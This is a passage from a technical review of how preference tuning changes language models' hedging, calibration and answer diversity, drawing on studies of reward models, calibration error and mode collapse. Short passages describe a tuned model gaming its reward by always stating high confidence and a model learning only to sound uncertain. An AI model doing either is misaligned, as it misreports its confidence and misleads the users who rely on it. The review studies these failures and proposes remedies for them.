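*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that tuning discourages epistemic hedges. The researchers gave nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families 284 multiple-choice questions, each with 49 different instructions. Most of the instructions asked for a level of certainty, step-by-step reasoning or both. The researchers read samples of the answers, wrote search patterns for expressions of certainty or uncertainty, and checked the results by hand. They repeated this six times, until the patterns were over 90% accurate. They identified 76 "strengtheners", such as "I'm 100% certain", and 105 "weakeners", such as "I'm not sure, maybe".

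Without special instructions, the models expressed certainty or uncertainty in at most about 5% of answers. Across the other instructions, 20% of answers contained strengtheners, such as "I'm certain", and 14% contained weakeners. Answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and answers with weakeners 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. The expressions therefore carried some information about accuracy, but strengtheners were a poor guide to whether an answer was right.

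To find where this pattern began, the researchers compared three GPT-3 models, which they classed as base, SFT and RLHF. The base and SFT models used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the RLHF model used more strengtheners. The same reversal appeared between the Llama 2 base and chat models, but the chat models had been through both SFT and RLHF, so only the GPT-3 comparison points to preference tuning in particular. Outsiders can't check whether those three GPT-3 models differed in other ways. Most of the prompts also asked for expressions of certainty, so the counts describe how the models worded their confidence on request. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) note in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that base models rarely express doubt unprompted, because they learned from authoritative-sounding internet text. Tuning may therefore have had few spontaneous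 hedges to remove.

### What raters and reward models penalize

Zhou and colleagues then looked for a cause in an open reward model from OpenAssistant. They gave it questions such as "What is the capital of X?" with responses such as "I think it's", and averaged the scores:

| Type of response | Mean reward score |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 |
| Strengthener | 0.82 |
| Weakener | −1.86 |

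Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain statements and weakeners corresponds to a probability of more than 99% that the plain statement is preferred. Strengtheners also scored well below plain statements, so the reward model's scores did not simply rise with how certain a statement sounded.

The preference data behind the reward model had a similar but much fainter pattern. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and strengtheners in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose texts with weakeners 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. They also chose texts with strengtheners less often than plain ones. Zhou and colleagues concluded that raters are biased against uncertainty but not towards certainty.

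That conclusion fits the numbers, but raters who cared only about accuracy would have produced the same pattern if hedged answers in the preference data were wrong more often, as they were in the researchers' own multiple-choice test.

*One Bias After Another* avoids this problem by holding the answer fixed. It tested five reward models, including the OpenAssistant one and several close to the best available, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers and leaving others plain. It argues that a good reward model should rank plain correct answers first, followed by hedged correct, hedged wrong and plain wrong ones. All five models instead scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer contained the hedge. The bias Zhou and colleagues found in one 2023 reward model is therefore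 also present in much newer ones, and it doesn't depend on hedged answers being worse.

People are less likely to notice factual errors in more assertive text, according to research summarized in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). A rater who misses an error because it is worded confidently will reward the error along with the wording, which can also reinforce the bias.

### Confidence stated as a number

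In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after each answer, which avoided having to decide what each verbal expression of confidence meant. They compared the SFT version of a Llama 3 8B model with a version further trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF), and the SFT version of a Tülu 2 7B model with one further trained with DPO. On a set of common-sense questions, the SFT models gave a wide range of ratings, while the PPO and DPO models gave mostly high ones.

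Both starting models had already been through SFT, so this is more direct evidence about preference tuning than the GPT-3 comparison. However, *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that SFT alone quadrupled the rate of confident errors in Tülu 3, so SFT can't be ruled out as a cause.

Reward models are again a possible explanation. Leng and colleagues added a confidence rating of 7 to 10 to one copy of an answer and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently gave the copy with the higher rating a higher score, even when human judges had rejected the answer. A model trained on these scores can raise its reward by writing "Confidence: 9" every time, without improving its answers.

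The researchers proposed two remedies. The first, PPO-M, gives the reward model further training on answers with random ratings attached, so that it learns to prefer high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during tuning:

r = r̂ + w · (r̂ − Δ) · (s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the answer's score with the confidence rating removed, Δ is a running average of recent scores, s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and w is a constant, which the researchers set to 2. If the running average is 1, an answer that scores 2 gets an adjusted score of 2.8 with a stated confidence of 0.9, but only 1.2 with 0.1. An answer that scores 0 gets −0.8 with a stated confidence of 0.9 and 0.8 with 0.1.

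Both remedies reduced the gap between stated confidence and accuracy compared with ordinary PPO, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved. On grade-school mathematics, PPO-M narrowed the gap for Llama 3 8B by 6.44 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. Adding prompts that asked for confidence, without correcting the reward, worked less well. A version for DPO also helped.

The remedies need no answer key, but they tie confidence to the reward model's score for an answer rather than to whether the answer is true. PPO-C's adjustment is also linear in the stated confidence, s, so the expected reward is highest at full confidence when an answer is likely to score above average, and at zero confidence when it is likely to score below average. This gives a model no incentive to state an intermediate confidence such as 60%, even when that is accurate.

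### Uncertainty words in current models

The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They allowed for the possibility that a model uses "perhaps" consistently but not in the way people do. If it did, a user could learn what the word means in that model's answers.

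The researchers measured a model's internal confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers to the same question and calculating the share that didn't contradict the sentence. They then averaged this confidence across all sentences containing a given expression. If "I think" appears in three sentences with confidences of 90%, 70% and 50%, its average is 70%.

The average confidence of each expression was fairly stable within one dataset but less so across datasets. For GPT-5, the average learned from one part of a dataset missed the confidence of sentences in another part by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, and of sentences in a different dataset by 0.26. Different expressions also had similar averages, so "likely" and "possibly" often conveyed much the same confidence.

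Most models ranked the expressions in a similar order across datasets, largely because of the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan excluded unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, but it stayed at about 0.78 for the small Qwen3-1.7B.

Current models' hedging is therefore somewhat related to their confidence, but whether a model hedges is usually a better sign of its confidence than which hedging word it uses. Liu and Cohan didn't compare training stages, so we can't tell from their work whether preference tuning causes the weak connection.

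### Too few hedges and too many

Sorting the evidence by kind removes much of the conflict between "tuning removes hedges" and "tuned models hedge too much".

| Kind | What it changes | Evidence on tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic hedge | Commitment to a claim | Reward models usually penalize it, and stated confidence rises after PPO and DPO |
| Disclaimer | Coverage or wording | Very common in some models and absent in others |
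| Vagueness | Content | Reward models favor it more than people do |

A single answer can be both overconfident and evasive if it uses too little of one kind of hedging and too much of another. For example, it might call dosage complicated, state the wrong dose without qualification, and then tell the user to see a doctor.

Bakhshi found a similar mixture in 75 essays by four recent models. Performed hesitancy, which only sounds like doubt, appeared about 0.11 times per sentence, twice the rate in human essays. The models used genuine uncertainty markers at a rate between those of expert and non-expert writers. About 24% of the models' essays left the question open at the end, compared with 3% of the experts'. The prompts told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, which may have encouraged both genuine and performed doubt. The study compared the models with people, not with base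 models, so it can't show that tuning caused the excess.

The table leaves some questions open, because preference tuning can also increase epistemic hedges. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues edited 96 answers about images, changing phrases like "there is" to "there appears to be" and adding openings like "Based on the visual information in the image". Three language-model judges gave the edited answers slightly higher scores. In a preference dataset labelled by such judges, preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as rejected ones. After DPO on this data, the image model LLaVA produced 2.3 times as many hedges as before, and 4.1 times as many instances of "seems to be". Longer answers could explain some of the increase, but probably not all of it.

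The direction of the change therefore depends on the judges and the task. Liang and colleagues treat their judges' preference as a bias towards style, since the edits kept "the underlying claims". But the judges had flagged 56% to 64% of the original answers as containing things that weren't in the image. If an answer wrongly reports a dog, "there appears to be a dog" is a less serious error than "there is a dog", and *One Bias After Another* would rank the hedged version higher. The judges may have been partly right to prefer the hedges, although the added openings deserved no credit.

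### Is a lost hedge a change of style or of assertion?

One argument for treating hedges as style is that adding "I think" leaves the proposition unchanged. Speakers also hedge for social reasons. According to the guide in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, hedges are valuable because they make the other person less inclined to argue, so a speaker who is quite sure of a claim might soften it just to avoid an argument. If an assistant's "I think" is only a courtesy, removing it makes the assistant blunter without changing what it asserts.

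Yona and colleagues observe that a model that hedges every answer equally gives users no way to tell good answers from bad ones. Removing such hedges therefore takes away nothing that users could have used to choose between answers. In current models, hedges are only weakly linked to confidence, which gives this argument some support.

However, hedges affect whether people rely on an answer. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants only the beginning of an AI's answer to a hard question about capital cities, and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. Participants chose to rely on the AI nearly 90% of the time when the answer began with a strengthener, and just as often when it began with a plain statement. When it began with a weakener, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time. Removing "I'm not sure, maybe" could therefore lead most people to accept an answer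 they would otherwise have checked. The experiment used trivia questions and participants in the United States, and people may well be more careful about medical questions.

The effect can also persist after the misleading wording stops. In a 50-round version of the game, some participants received five confidently worded wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. They averaged only 86% in the remaining rounds, when the AI's wording was reliable again, while participants who had instead received five hedged correct answers recovered to 98%.

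Yona and colleagues define a hallucination as a confident error. On their account, a wrong answer with a suitable hedge is a hypothesis for the user to consider, much as a doctor may distinguish a suspicion from a diagnosis. If the model drops the hedge, the same proposition becomes a hallucination.

Losing an epistemic hedge is probably better counted as a change in assertion than in phrasing, because readers act on the difference, though it changes how strongly the model commits to a claim rather than the claim's content. How much the change matters depends on how informative the hedge was. Replacing "likely" with "possibly" may matter little in a model that uses them interchangeably. Removing all hedges also removes the contrast between hedged and unhedged answers, which is the most informative part of current models' uncertainty language. This reasoning doesn't apply to losing a disclaimer,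 which usually doesn't change the model's commitment, or to losing vagueness, which makes an answer assert more.

### Training models to express uncertainty honestly

A developer could avoid confident errors by training a model to decline whenever it is unsure, but this also throws out many correct answers. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model with typical ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones had to discard 52% of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. Hedging lets the model keep those answers and mark them as doubtful.

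Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to match their wording to their uncertainty. They sampled ten answers to each question, measured how far the samples agreed, and added a matching phrase, such as "likely" for 60% agreement and "certain" for 95%. They then fine-tuned the model on its own hedged answers. They scored each claim as one minus the gap between how confident it sounded and how consistently the model made it, so an unhedged claim that the model makes half the time scores 0.5.

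On a benchmark of little-known facts, training raised OLMo 2 13B's average score, with every confidence level weighted equally, from 0.52 to 0.78. Prompting the original model to express uncertainty had raised it only to 0.58. Training lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points across three benchmarks. Training can therefore greatly change how firmly a model commits to its answers while leaving the answers almost unchanged.

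The method does change the claim when confidence is very low. Eikema and colleagues express an agreement of 20% to 30% as "unlikely", so their model answered a question about who directed *Two of Us* with "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director". This suggests that somebody other than Elsley directed the film, but the user still doesn't know who.

Other researchers use reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains that a reward for correctness alone encourages guessing, since a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) therefore also scores the model's stated confidence. One such reward, given in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is

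R = v − (p − v)²

where v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, claiming 100% confidence earns 0.20 on average, while claiming 60% earns 0.36, the highest possible amount. In general, the average reward is greatest when p equals the true chance of being right. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule, and PPO-C's straight-line adjustment lacks it. The reward also still favors accuracy, because an honest model earns more on answers that are more likely to be right.

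*ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes models with a version of the Brier score, *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic rule, and *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence a model states while reasoning as well as in its final answer. All three methods require knowing whether an answer is correct, so they can't be applied directly to contested questions or personal advice, where preference judgments have the most influence.

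Yona and colleagues warn that a model might learn only to sound uncertain, for instance by hedging whenever a question mentions something rare. This rule could score well because models make more mistakes about rare things. To detect it, researchers could compare equally obscure questions on which the model's repeated answers agree or conflict. A model that had learned only the rule would hedge equally often on both.

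## Calibration of answers

A model's uncertainty can also show in the spread of its answers, which can be seen by asking the same question many times or by reading the model's probabilities. In this section, "confidence" means the probability that a model gives to its most likely answer, however certain the answer sounds. Base models' confidence often matches their accuracy quite well, but tuned models' confidence is usually too high.

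### Calibration error

Researchers usually measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort N answers into bins by confidence and compute

ECE = Σ (|B_m| / N) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here |B_m| is the number of answers in bin m, acc(B_m) is the share of them that are right, conf(B_m) is their average confidence, and the sum runs over the bins. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of zero. Suppose 100 answers fall into two bins. The first has 60 answers, of which 80% are right, with an average confidence of 95%. The second has 40 answers, of which 60% are right, with an average confidence of 65%. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

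The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins. A low error also doesn't mean the confidence is useful. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model could get its error close to zero by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. Nobody could then use the confidence to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Some researchers therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

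When a question has lettered options, a single token such as "B" is the whole answer, so the model's confidence is the probability of that token. Calibration measured this way is called token-level calibration. With free answers, the probability is split between phrasings such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Semantic calibration therefore uses semantic confidence, which is the share of answers in the largest semantic class, a group of answers with the same meaning. If tuning only taught a model to always write "It's Paris" instead of "Paris", its token probabilities would change a lot but its semantic confidence would stay the same.

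### Early evidence

The first well-known results were at the token level. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large base models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, provided the prompt listed the options with letters. Replacing one option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration. They also ran a quick experiment on an assistant trained from the same base models with RLHF. Its calibration looked very poor, but flattening its probabilities by one fixed amount largely repaired it on three tests.

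OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the model's calibration error rose from 0.007 to 0.074. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it can't show how much of the increase came from preference tuning.

Few developers have published such figures since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any.

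### Why base models should be calibrated

Nakkiran and colleagues propose and test an explanation for why a model trained to predict tokens would have calibrated probabilities for whole answers.

They sample 50 answers to each question and count the model as right if the largest semantic class matches the correct answer. The model is semantically calibrated if, for example, the largest class is right on 70% of the questions where the model's semantic confidence is 70%.

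Suppose a base model has 70% confidence on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Base models learn by minimizing cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the text that followed. This model could lower its loss by scaling down the probabilities of all answers in its most probable class until they totaled 60%, and scaling up the probabilities of all other answers to match. This would lower the loss by an average of 0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.02 nats per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

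The rest of the argument is less rigorous. It assumes that training on huge amounts of text makes all the easy improvements, and that this adjustment is easy for a model that writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" answers less likely overall, the model has to change its probabilities from the first token on, so before writing any answer it needs some internal estimate of how its answers will divide among the classes.

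This leads to three predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning may destroy this calibration, because they optimize something other than cross-entropy. Step-by-step reasoning may also destroy it, even in base models, because the final answer to a hard problem is difficult to predict before the model has done the reasoning.

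Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of trivia and factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. They tested the reasoning style only on the mathematics problems.

| Answer style | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| A word or phrase | Well calibrated | Often overconfident |
| A full sentence | Well calibrated | Often overconfident |
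| Step-by-step reasoning | Underconfident | Underconfident on grade-school problems, overconfident on harder ones |

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters. Their calibration was similar whether they answered in a word or a sentence, which is good evidence that this kind of calibration concerns the claims and not their phrasing. On grade-school problems, the underconfidence with reasoning meant that the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a modest lead over the others.

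To test the proposed mechanism, the researchers also gave each of five base models a small add-on, trained to predict from the question alone how the model's own answers would divide among the classes. Where the add-on predicted poorly, the model's calibration also tended to be poor. This correlation, across 15 combinations of model and answer style, supports the theory but does not prove it.

Semantic confidence measured from one wording of a question can misstate how uncertain a model is about the underlying question, and this design doesn't address that weakness. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Mapping from Meaning* that a model may spread its answers differently when a question is reworded. For example, "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" should produce the same distribution of answers, but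 may not. They found that asking six paraphrases once each separated right answers from wrong ones better than asking one version six times.

### Which stage of training does the damage

Two comparisons of consecutive checkpoints suggest that DPO worsens calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral 7B with a version trained with SFT and another trained with SFT and then DPO. The DPO version was much worse calibrated than the other two. This fits their theory, since SFT uses the same loss as base model training and DPO doesn't.

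Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, tested the three Tülu 3 8B checkpoints on multiple-choice medical questions. The calibration error was 14.9% after SFT, 25.1% after DPO and 25.2% after the final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable answers. A closely related base model, Llama 3 8B, had an error of 9.5% on the same benchmark, so SFT may also have worsened calibration, but DPO seems to have worsened it more. These are among the few calibration results that isolate preference tuning.

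*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) examines post-training as a whole and separates its effect from that of the chat template. The researchers tested six pairs of base and tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. They gave each tuned model the questions twice, once in the base model's plain format and once in its own chat template.

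| Averages over six pairs | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain format | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Tuned model, plain format | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Tuned model, chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 |

The paper describes these changes as a 3.7% gain in accuracy, a 13.1% increase in calibration error from tuning, and a further 2.74% increase from the template. All three figures are percentage-point differences. In relative terms, tuning more than tripled the calibration error.

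The averages hide large differences between models. Tuning raised the error of Llama 3.1 70B only from 0.057 to 0.080, but that of Gemma 3 4B from 0.062 to 0.384. With the chat template, Gemma 3 4B's error reached 0.42, about what it would be if the model were certain of every answer, since it got 42% of the questions wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, the template added almost as much error as tuning had. The chat prompt also had slightly different instructions, so the markers for whose turn it is may not account for the whole effect.

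Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found a more striking effect of format when they showed models a question with a proposed answer and measured how probable the models considered it that the answer was true. The answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn. Tuned models gave identical answers an average of 15.8 points more confidence when the answers appeared in the assistant's turn. The researchers call this an "ownership bias". It makes calibration figures for chat models hard to interpret without knowing the prompt.

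### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Rewarding correct answers gives a model no incentive to stay calibrated. As with a reward model's scores, the model gets the most reward by always giving the best-scoring answer. If answer A has a 70% chance of being right and answer B has a 20% chance, that means answering A every time, rather than answering A 70% of the time and B 20% of the time.

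Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, give a proof along these lines. They overstate it by claiming that the best possible model must always produce one particular response, when a model that varied among several correct responses would get the same reward. But when they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and tested it on a 2024 competition, its average confidence did rise, from about 0.88 to over 0.98. Its calibration error, counting only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

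Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, found that the same kind of training barely changed calibration error. They trained three models on factual questions, grouped the answers by meaning, and averaged the error over four datasets.

| Model | Before training | Rewarding correctness | Also rewarding the right pattern of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 |
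| Qwen | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 |

The results may differ because competition mathematics involves long reasoning and these questions mostly don't, or because the two papers define confidence differently. Yu and colleagues use exp(−SE), where SE is semantic entropy. If a model's answers split 70%, 20% and 10%, this gives about 0.45, while Nakkiran and colleagues would report 0.70. A model perfectly calibrated by one measure would therefore look miscalibrated by the other.

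The last column shows the researchers' remedy, which adds a reward when correct answers to the same question agree and when wrong answers disagree. Accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training in most cases. The method changes how often the model gives each answer, rather than asking it to report its confidence. A user who would have received the model's most common wrong answer may now receive a different wrong answer, so the mistake is easier to detect by asking again.

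### A study that found the reverse

In *Resisting Correction*, Cataneo (2026) reports that calibration improved with tuning. On 500 grade-school mathematics problems, the calibration error was 0.65 for the base version of Llama 3.2 3B and 0.28 for the tuned version.

The most likely explanation is that the tuned model is better at mathematics. If a model is certain of every answer, its calibration error equals the share of its answers that are wrong. Two models that were always certain would therefore have errors of 0.65 and 0.28 if they solved 35% and 72% of the problems. Cataneo gives no accuracy figures, but these percentages are plausible, since the base models in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' study solved at most 30% of such problems. Ma and colleagues warn that calibration error can fall for this reason during reinforcement learning, so they also report the version that counts only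 overconfidence. Other studies tested subjects where tuning raises accuracy by only a few points, too little to offset the rise in confidence.

The result also comes from one small model on one kind of problem, where calibration can differ greatly between direct and step-by-step answers. It is a good reason to report accuracy alongside calibration error, but only weak evidence that tuning improves calibration.

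### Sharpening and reordering

Tuning can raise a model's confidence in two ways, which affect what it asserts differently. Suppose that on each of 1,000 questions, a base model gives answer A a probability of 70%, B 20% and C 10%. Suppose also that these probabilities are accurate, so A is right on 700 questions, B on 200 and C on 100.

Tuning may sharpen the distribution. For example, squaring the three probabilities gives 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, and dividing each by their sum, 0.54, gives about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. A is still the most common answer and still right on 70% of the questions, but the model's confidence in it is now 91%.

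In the exact solution to the tuning objective, this happens when an answer's score is β times the logarithm of its starting probability, because tuning then squares each probability. Real scores won't follow that rule exactly, but they may come close if judges favor correct answers and the base model's more probable answers are more often correct.

The other possibility is that tuning reorders the answers. If judges like something about B, and tuning multiplies B's weight by four, B becomes the most common answer.

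| | A | B | C | Most common answer is right | A single answer is right | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70% | 20% | 10% | 70% | 54% | 0 |
| Sharpened | 91% | 7% | 2% | 70% | 65% | 0.21 |
| Reordered | 44% | 50% | 6% | 20% | 41% | 0.30 |

The column headed "A single answer is right" gives the chance that a user who asks once gets the right answer. For the base model this is 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 54%. Sharpening raises it to 65%, because the model gives its unlikely answers less often. So sharpening makes the model more useful to someone who reads one answer, even though it worsens the calibration.

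### What a change of temperature can repair

Researchers often try to restore calibration by rescaling a model's probabilities:

p′ᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/T)

T is the temperature. Values above 1 flatten the distribution and values below 1 sharpen it. In the example, a temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability and restores 70%, 20% and 10% exactly. Kadavath and colleagues needed a temperature of 2.5, as if RLHF had raised the base model's probabilities to the power of 2.5.

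Changing the temperature cannot calibrate the reordered distribution, because it never changes which answer has the highest probability. That answer is B. With three possible answers, B's probability is always at least a third, but B is right only a fifth of the time.

Tuning does more than sharpen a model's probabilities, although a single temperature often works well in practice. Pure sharpening would keep the model's top choice the same, so accuracy on multiple-choice questions would not change. In the study by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, accuracy rose by an average of 3.7 points in the same plain format. The tuned models must therefore have changed their top choice on at least 3.7% of the questions on average, and probably on more, because some changes would have been from right to wrong. For Gemma 3 4B, the minimum is 7.5%.

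To deal with this mixture, Luo and colleagues choose a temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities close to the base model's, which needs no answer key. When they used every question, the tuned model ended up underconfident because of the questions on which the two models disagreed. On those questions, the base model gives the tuned model's choice a low probability, although tuning has often made that choice more accurate, and this pushes the temperature too high. Using only the questions on which the models agreed solved most of the problem. The calibration error of the Tülu 3 checkpoint after DPO fell from 25.1% to 5.4%. For Gemma 3 12B on MMLU, it fell from 23.7% to 8.6%, slightly better than choosing the temperature with a small set of questions with known answers.

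These results suggest that much of the loss in calibration comes from general overconfidence. They don't show that rescaling restores the base model's distribution, since a low calibration error requires only that confidence and accuracy match on average within each bin.

The excess confidence also varies. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, found that predicting a separate temperature for each token improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods. In some models the probabilities are so extreme that simple rescaling can do little, because raising a probability of 1.0 to a power leaves it unchanged. According to *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o Mini gave a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. With a more elaborate correction, GPT-4o's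 calibration error still stayed below 5% on every benchmark in the paper.

### Does lost calibration change what a model asserts?

If tuning reorders the answers, it plainly changes what the model asserts, because the model's usual claim is different. Sharpening is harder to classify. The usual claim stays the same, and the wording of each answer may too, but the distribution of answers changes. Users now receive claim A 91% of the time instead of 70%, and a minority claim that one user in five used to read has nearly disappeared.

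Whether the model has also become more committed to A depends on what the spread of its answers meant before tuning. A person who is 70% sure of a name will normally give the same name all ten times they are asked, and nobody would call that overconfident. A base model learned to match the frequencies in text, so its probability of writing an answer doubles as an estimate of the probability that the answer is right. Preference tuning rewards good answers and gives the model no reason to keep these two probabilities equal. The model could stop varying its answers and still hold an accurate estimate, somewhere else, of how likely they are to be right. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found some evidence of this in GPT-4, whose stated confidence was better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after temperature scaling.

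On this view, sharpening removes a signal of doubt without adding a claim of certainty. This still affects anyone who relied on the signal. A user who asks the same question ten times will see about nine matching answers instead of seven, and may wrongly take this as confirmation. Software that uses the signal to send doubtful questions to a stronger model will send too few.

Most users see only one answer and none of the probabilities, so they can learn of a model's doubt only from its wording. Raising the temperature doesn't add that doubt to the wording. Zhou and colleagues tried the highest available settings, and the models were still more likely to express certainty than doubt. In the example, sampling at a temperature of 2 would restore perfect calibration but lower the chance that a user's single answer is right from 65% to 54%, and the wrong answers would sound just as sure as before.

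## Loss of diversity in words and in ideas

Tuning can make a model's answers less varied, for open-ended requests as well as factual questions. A user who asks ten times for a joke about coffee may get much the same joke each time. Researchers call this concentration on a few typical outputs mode collapse. Most studies find that tuned models' outputs are more alike than base models' in at least some respects. Findings differ on whether the models lose ideas or only ways of phrasing them, and on how much of the loss preference tuning causes.

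### Kinds of diversity

*Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) distinguishes lexical diversity (variety of vocabulary), syntactic diversity (variety of sentence structure) and semantic diversity (variety of meaning). Suppose a model suggests three uses for an old ladder: "Turn it into a bookshelf", "It would make a nice bookcase" and "Hang pots from it". The first two differ in vocabulary and sentence structure but suggest the same use, so the three suggestions contain only two ideas.

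Researchers usually measure lexical diversity by counting distinct n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. They can measure syntactic diversity by comparing diagrams of sentence structure, and they usually measure semantic diversity by averaging the distances between embeddings, though embeddings are an imperfect guide to ideas. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), models wrote mathematics problems for students and feedback on essays. Further training with SFT or DPO reduced the overlap in word sequences by 11% to 13% on average and the similarity of embeddings by 16% to 21%. Yet 96% of the acceptable mathematics problems still asked students to compute or construct something, leaving 4% for the other seven types of task.

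Per-input diversity is variety among a model's answers to one prompt, and across-input diversity is variety among its answers to different prompts. A model that always tells the same joke about coffee and the same joke about tea has no per-input diversity, although the two jokes may be quite different. A single answer can also contain variety, for instance by listing several uses for a ladder.

### RLHF compared with SFT

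Much of the later debate starts from *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning against a reward model. They also tested released instruction-following models. To measure diversity, they sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs and compared the outputs by distinct n-grams, embeddings, and how often sentences entailed or contradicted one another.

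The RLHF model's answers to the same prompt were substantially less diverse than the SFT model's. On some measures, its answers to different prompts were also more alike. The RLHF model started from the SFT model, so this comparison isolates the effect of preference tuning. But the RLHF model also performed better than the SFT model on kinds of input that weren't in the training data.

Later comparisons of consecutive checkpoints differ on which stage matters most. Khoriaty and colleagues measured diversity by how poorly a language model predicts each new answer given the earlier ones. By this measure, OLMo 2 7B's diversity fell after SFT, again after DPO, and again after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. In the two versions of Olmo 3 described earlier, SFT removed more diversity than DPO did.

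Guo and colleagues measured across-input diversity in the story continuations an earlier OLMo model wrote for thousands of prompts. SFT had little effect. DPO reduced syntactic diversity but increased lexical diversity, so the stories used a wider vocabulary in a narrower range of sentence structures. Six pairs of base and tuned models showed the same pattern, along with a smaller drop in semantic diversity.

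### Counting only usable answers

A base model can look varied because much of its output is useless. Shypula and colleagues therefore measured "effective semantic diversity", which counts only outputs that are good enough and differ in meaning. They sampled 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended programming tasks. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result for every test input.

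The valid programs from preference-tuned models included a higher share of duplicates than those from SFT models. But preference-tuned models wrote so many more valid programs that they still produced more distinct ones. For example, suppose 12 of an SFT model's 32 programs are valid and do 9 different things, while 24 of a preference-tuned model's 32 programs are valid and do 14 different things. The share of valid programs that are distinct falls from 75% to 58%, but the user has five more distinct programs to choose from.

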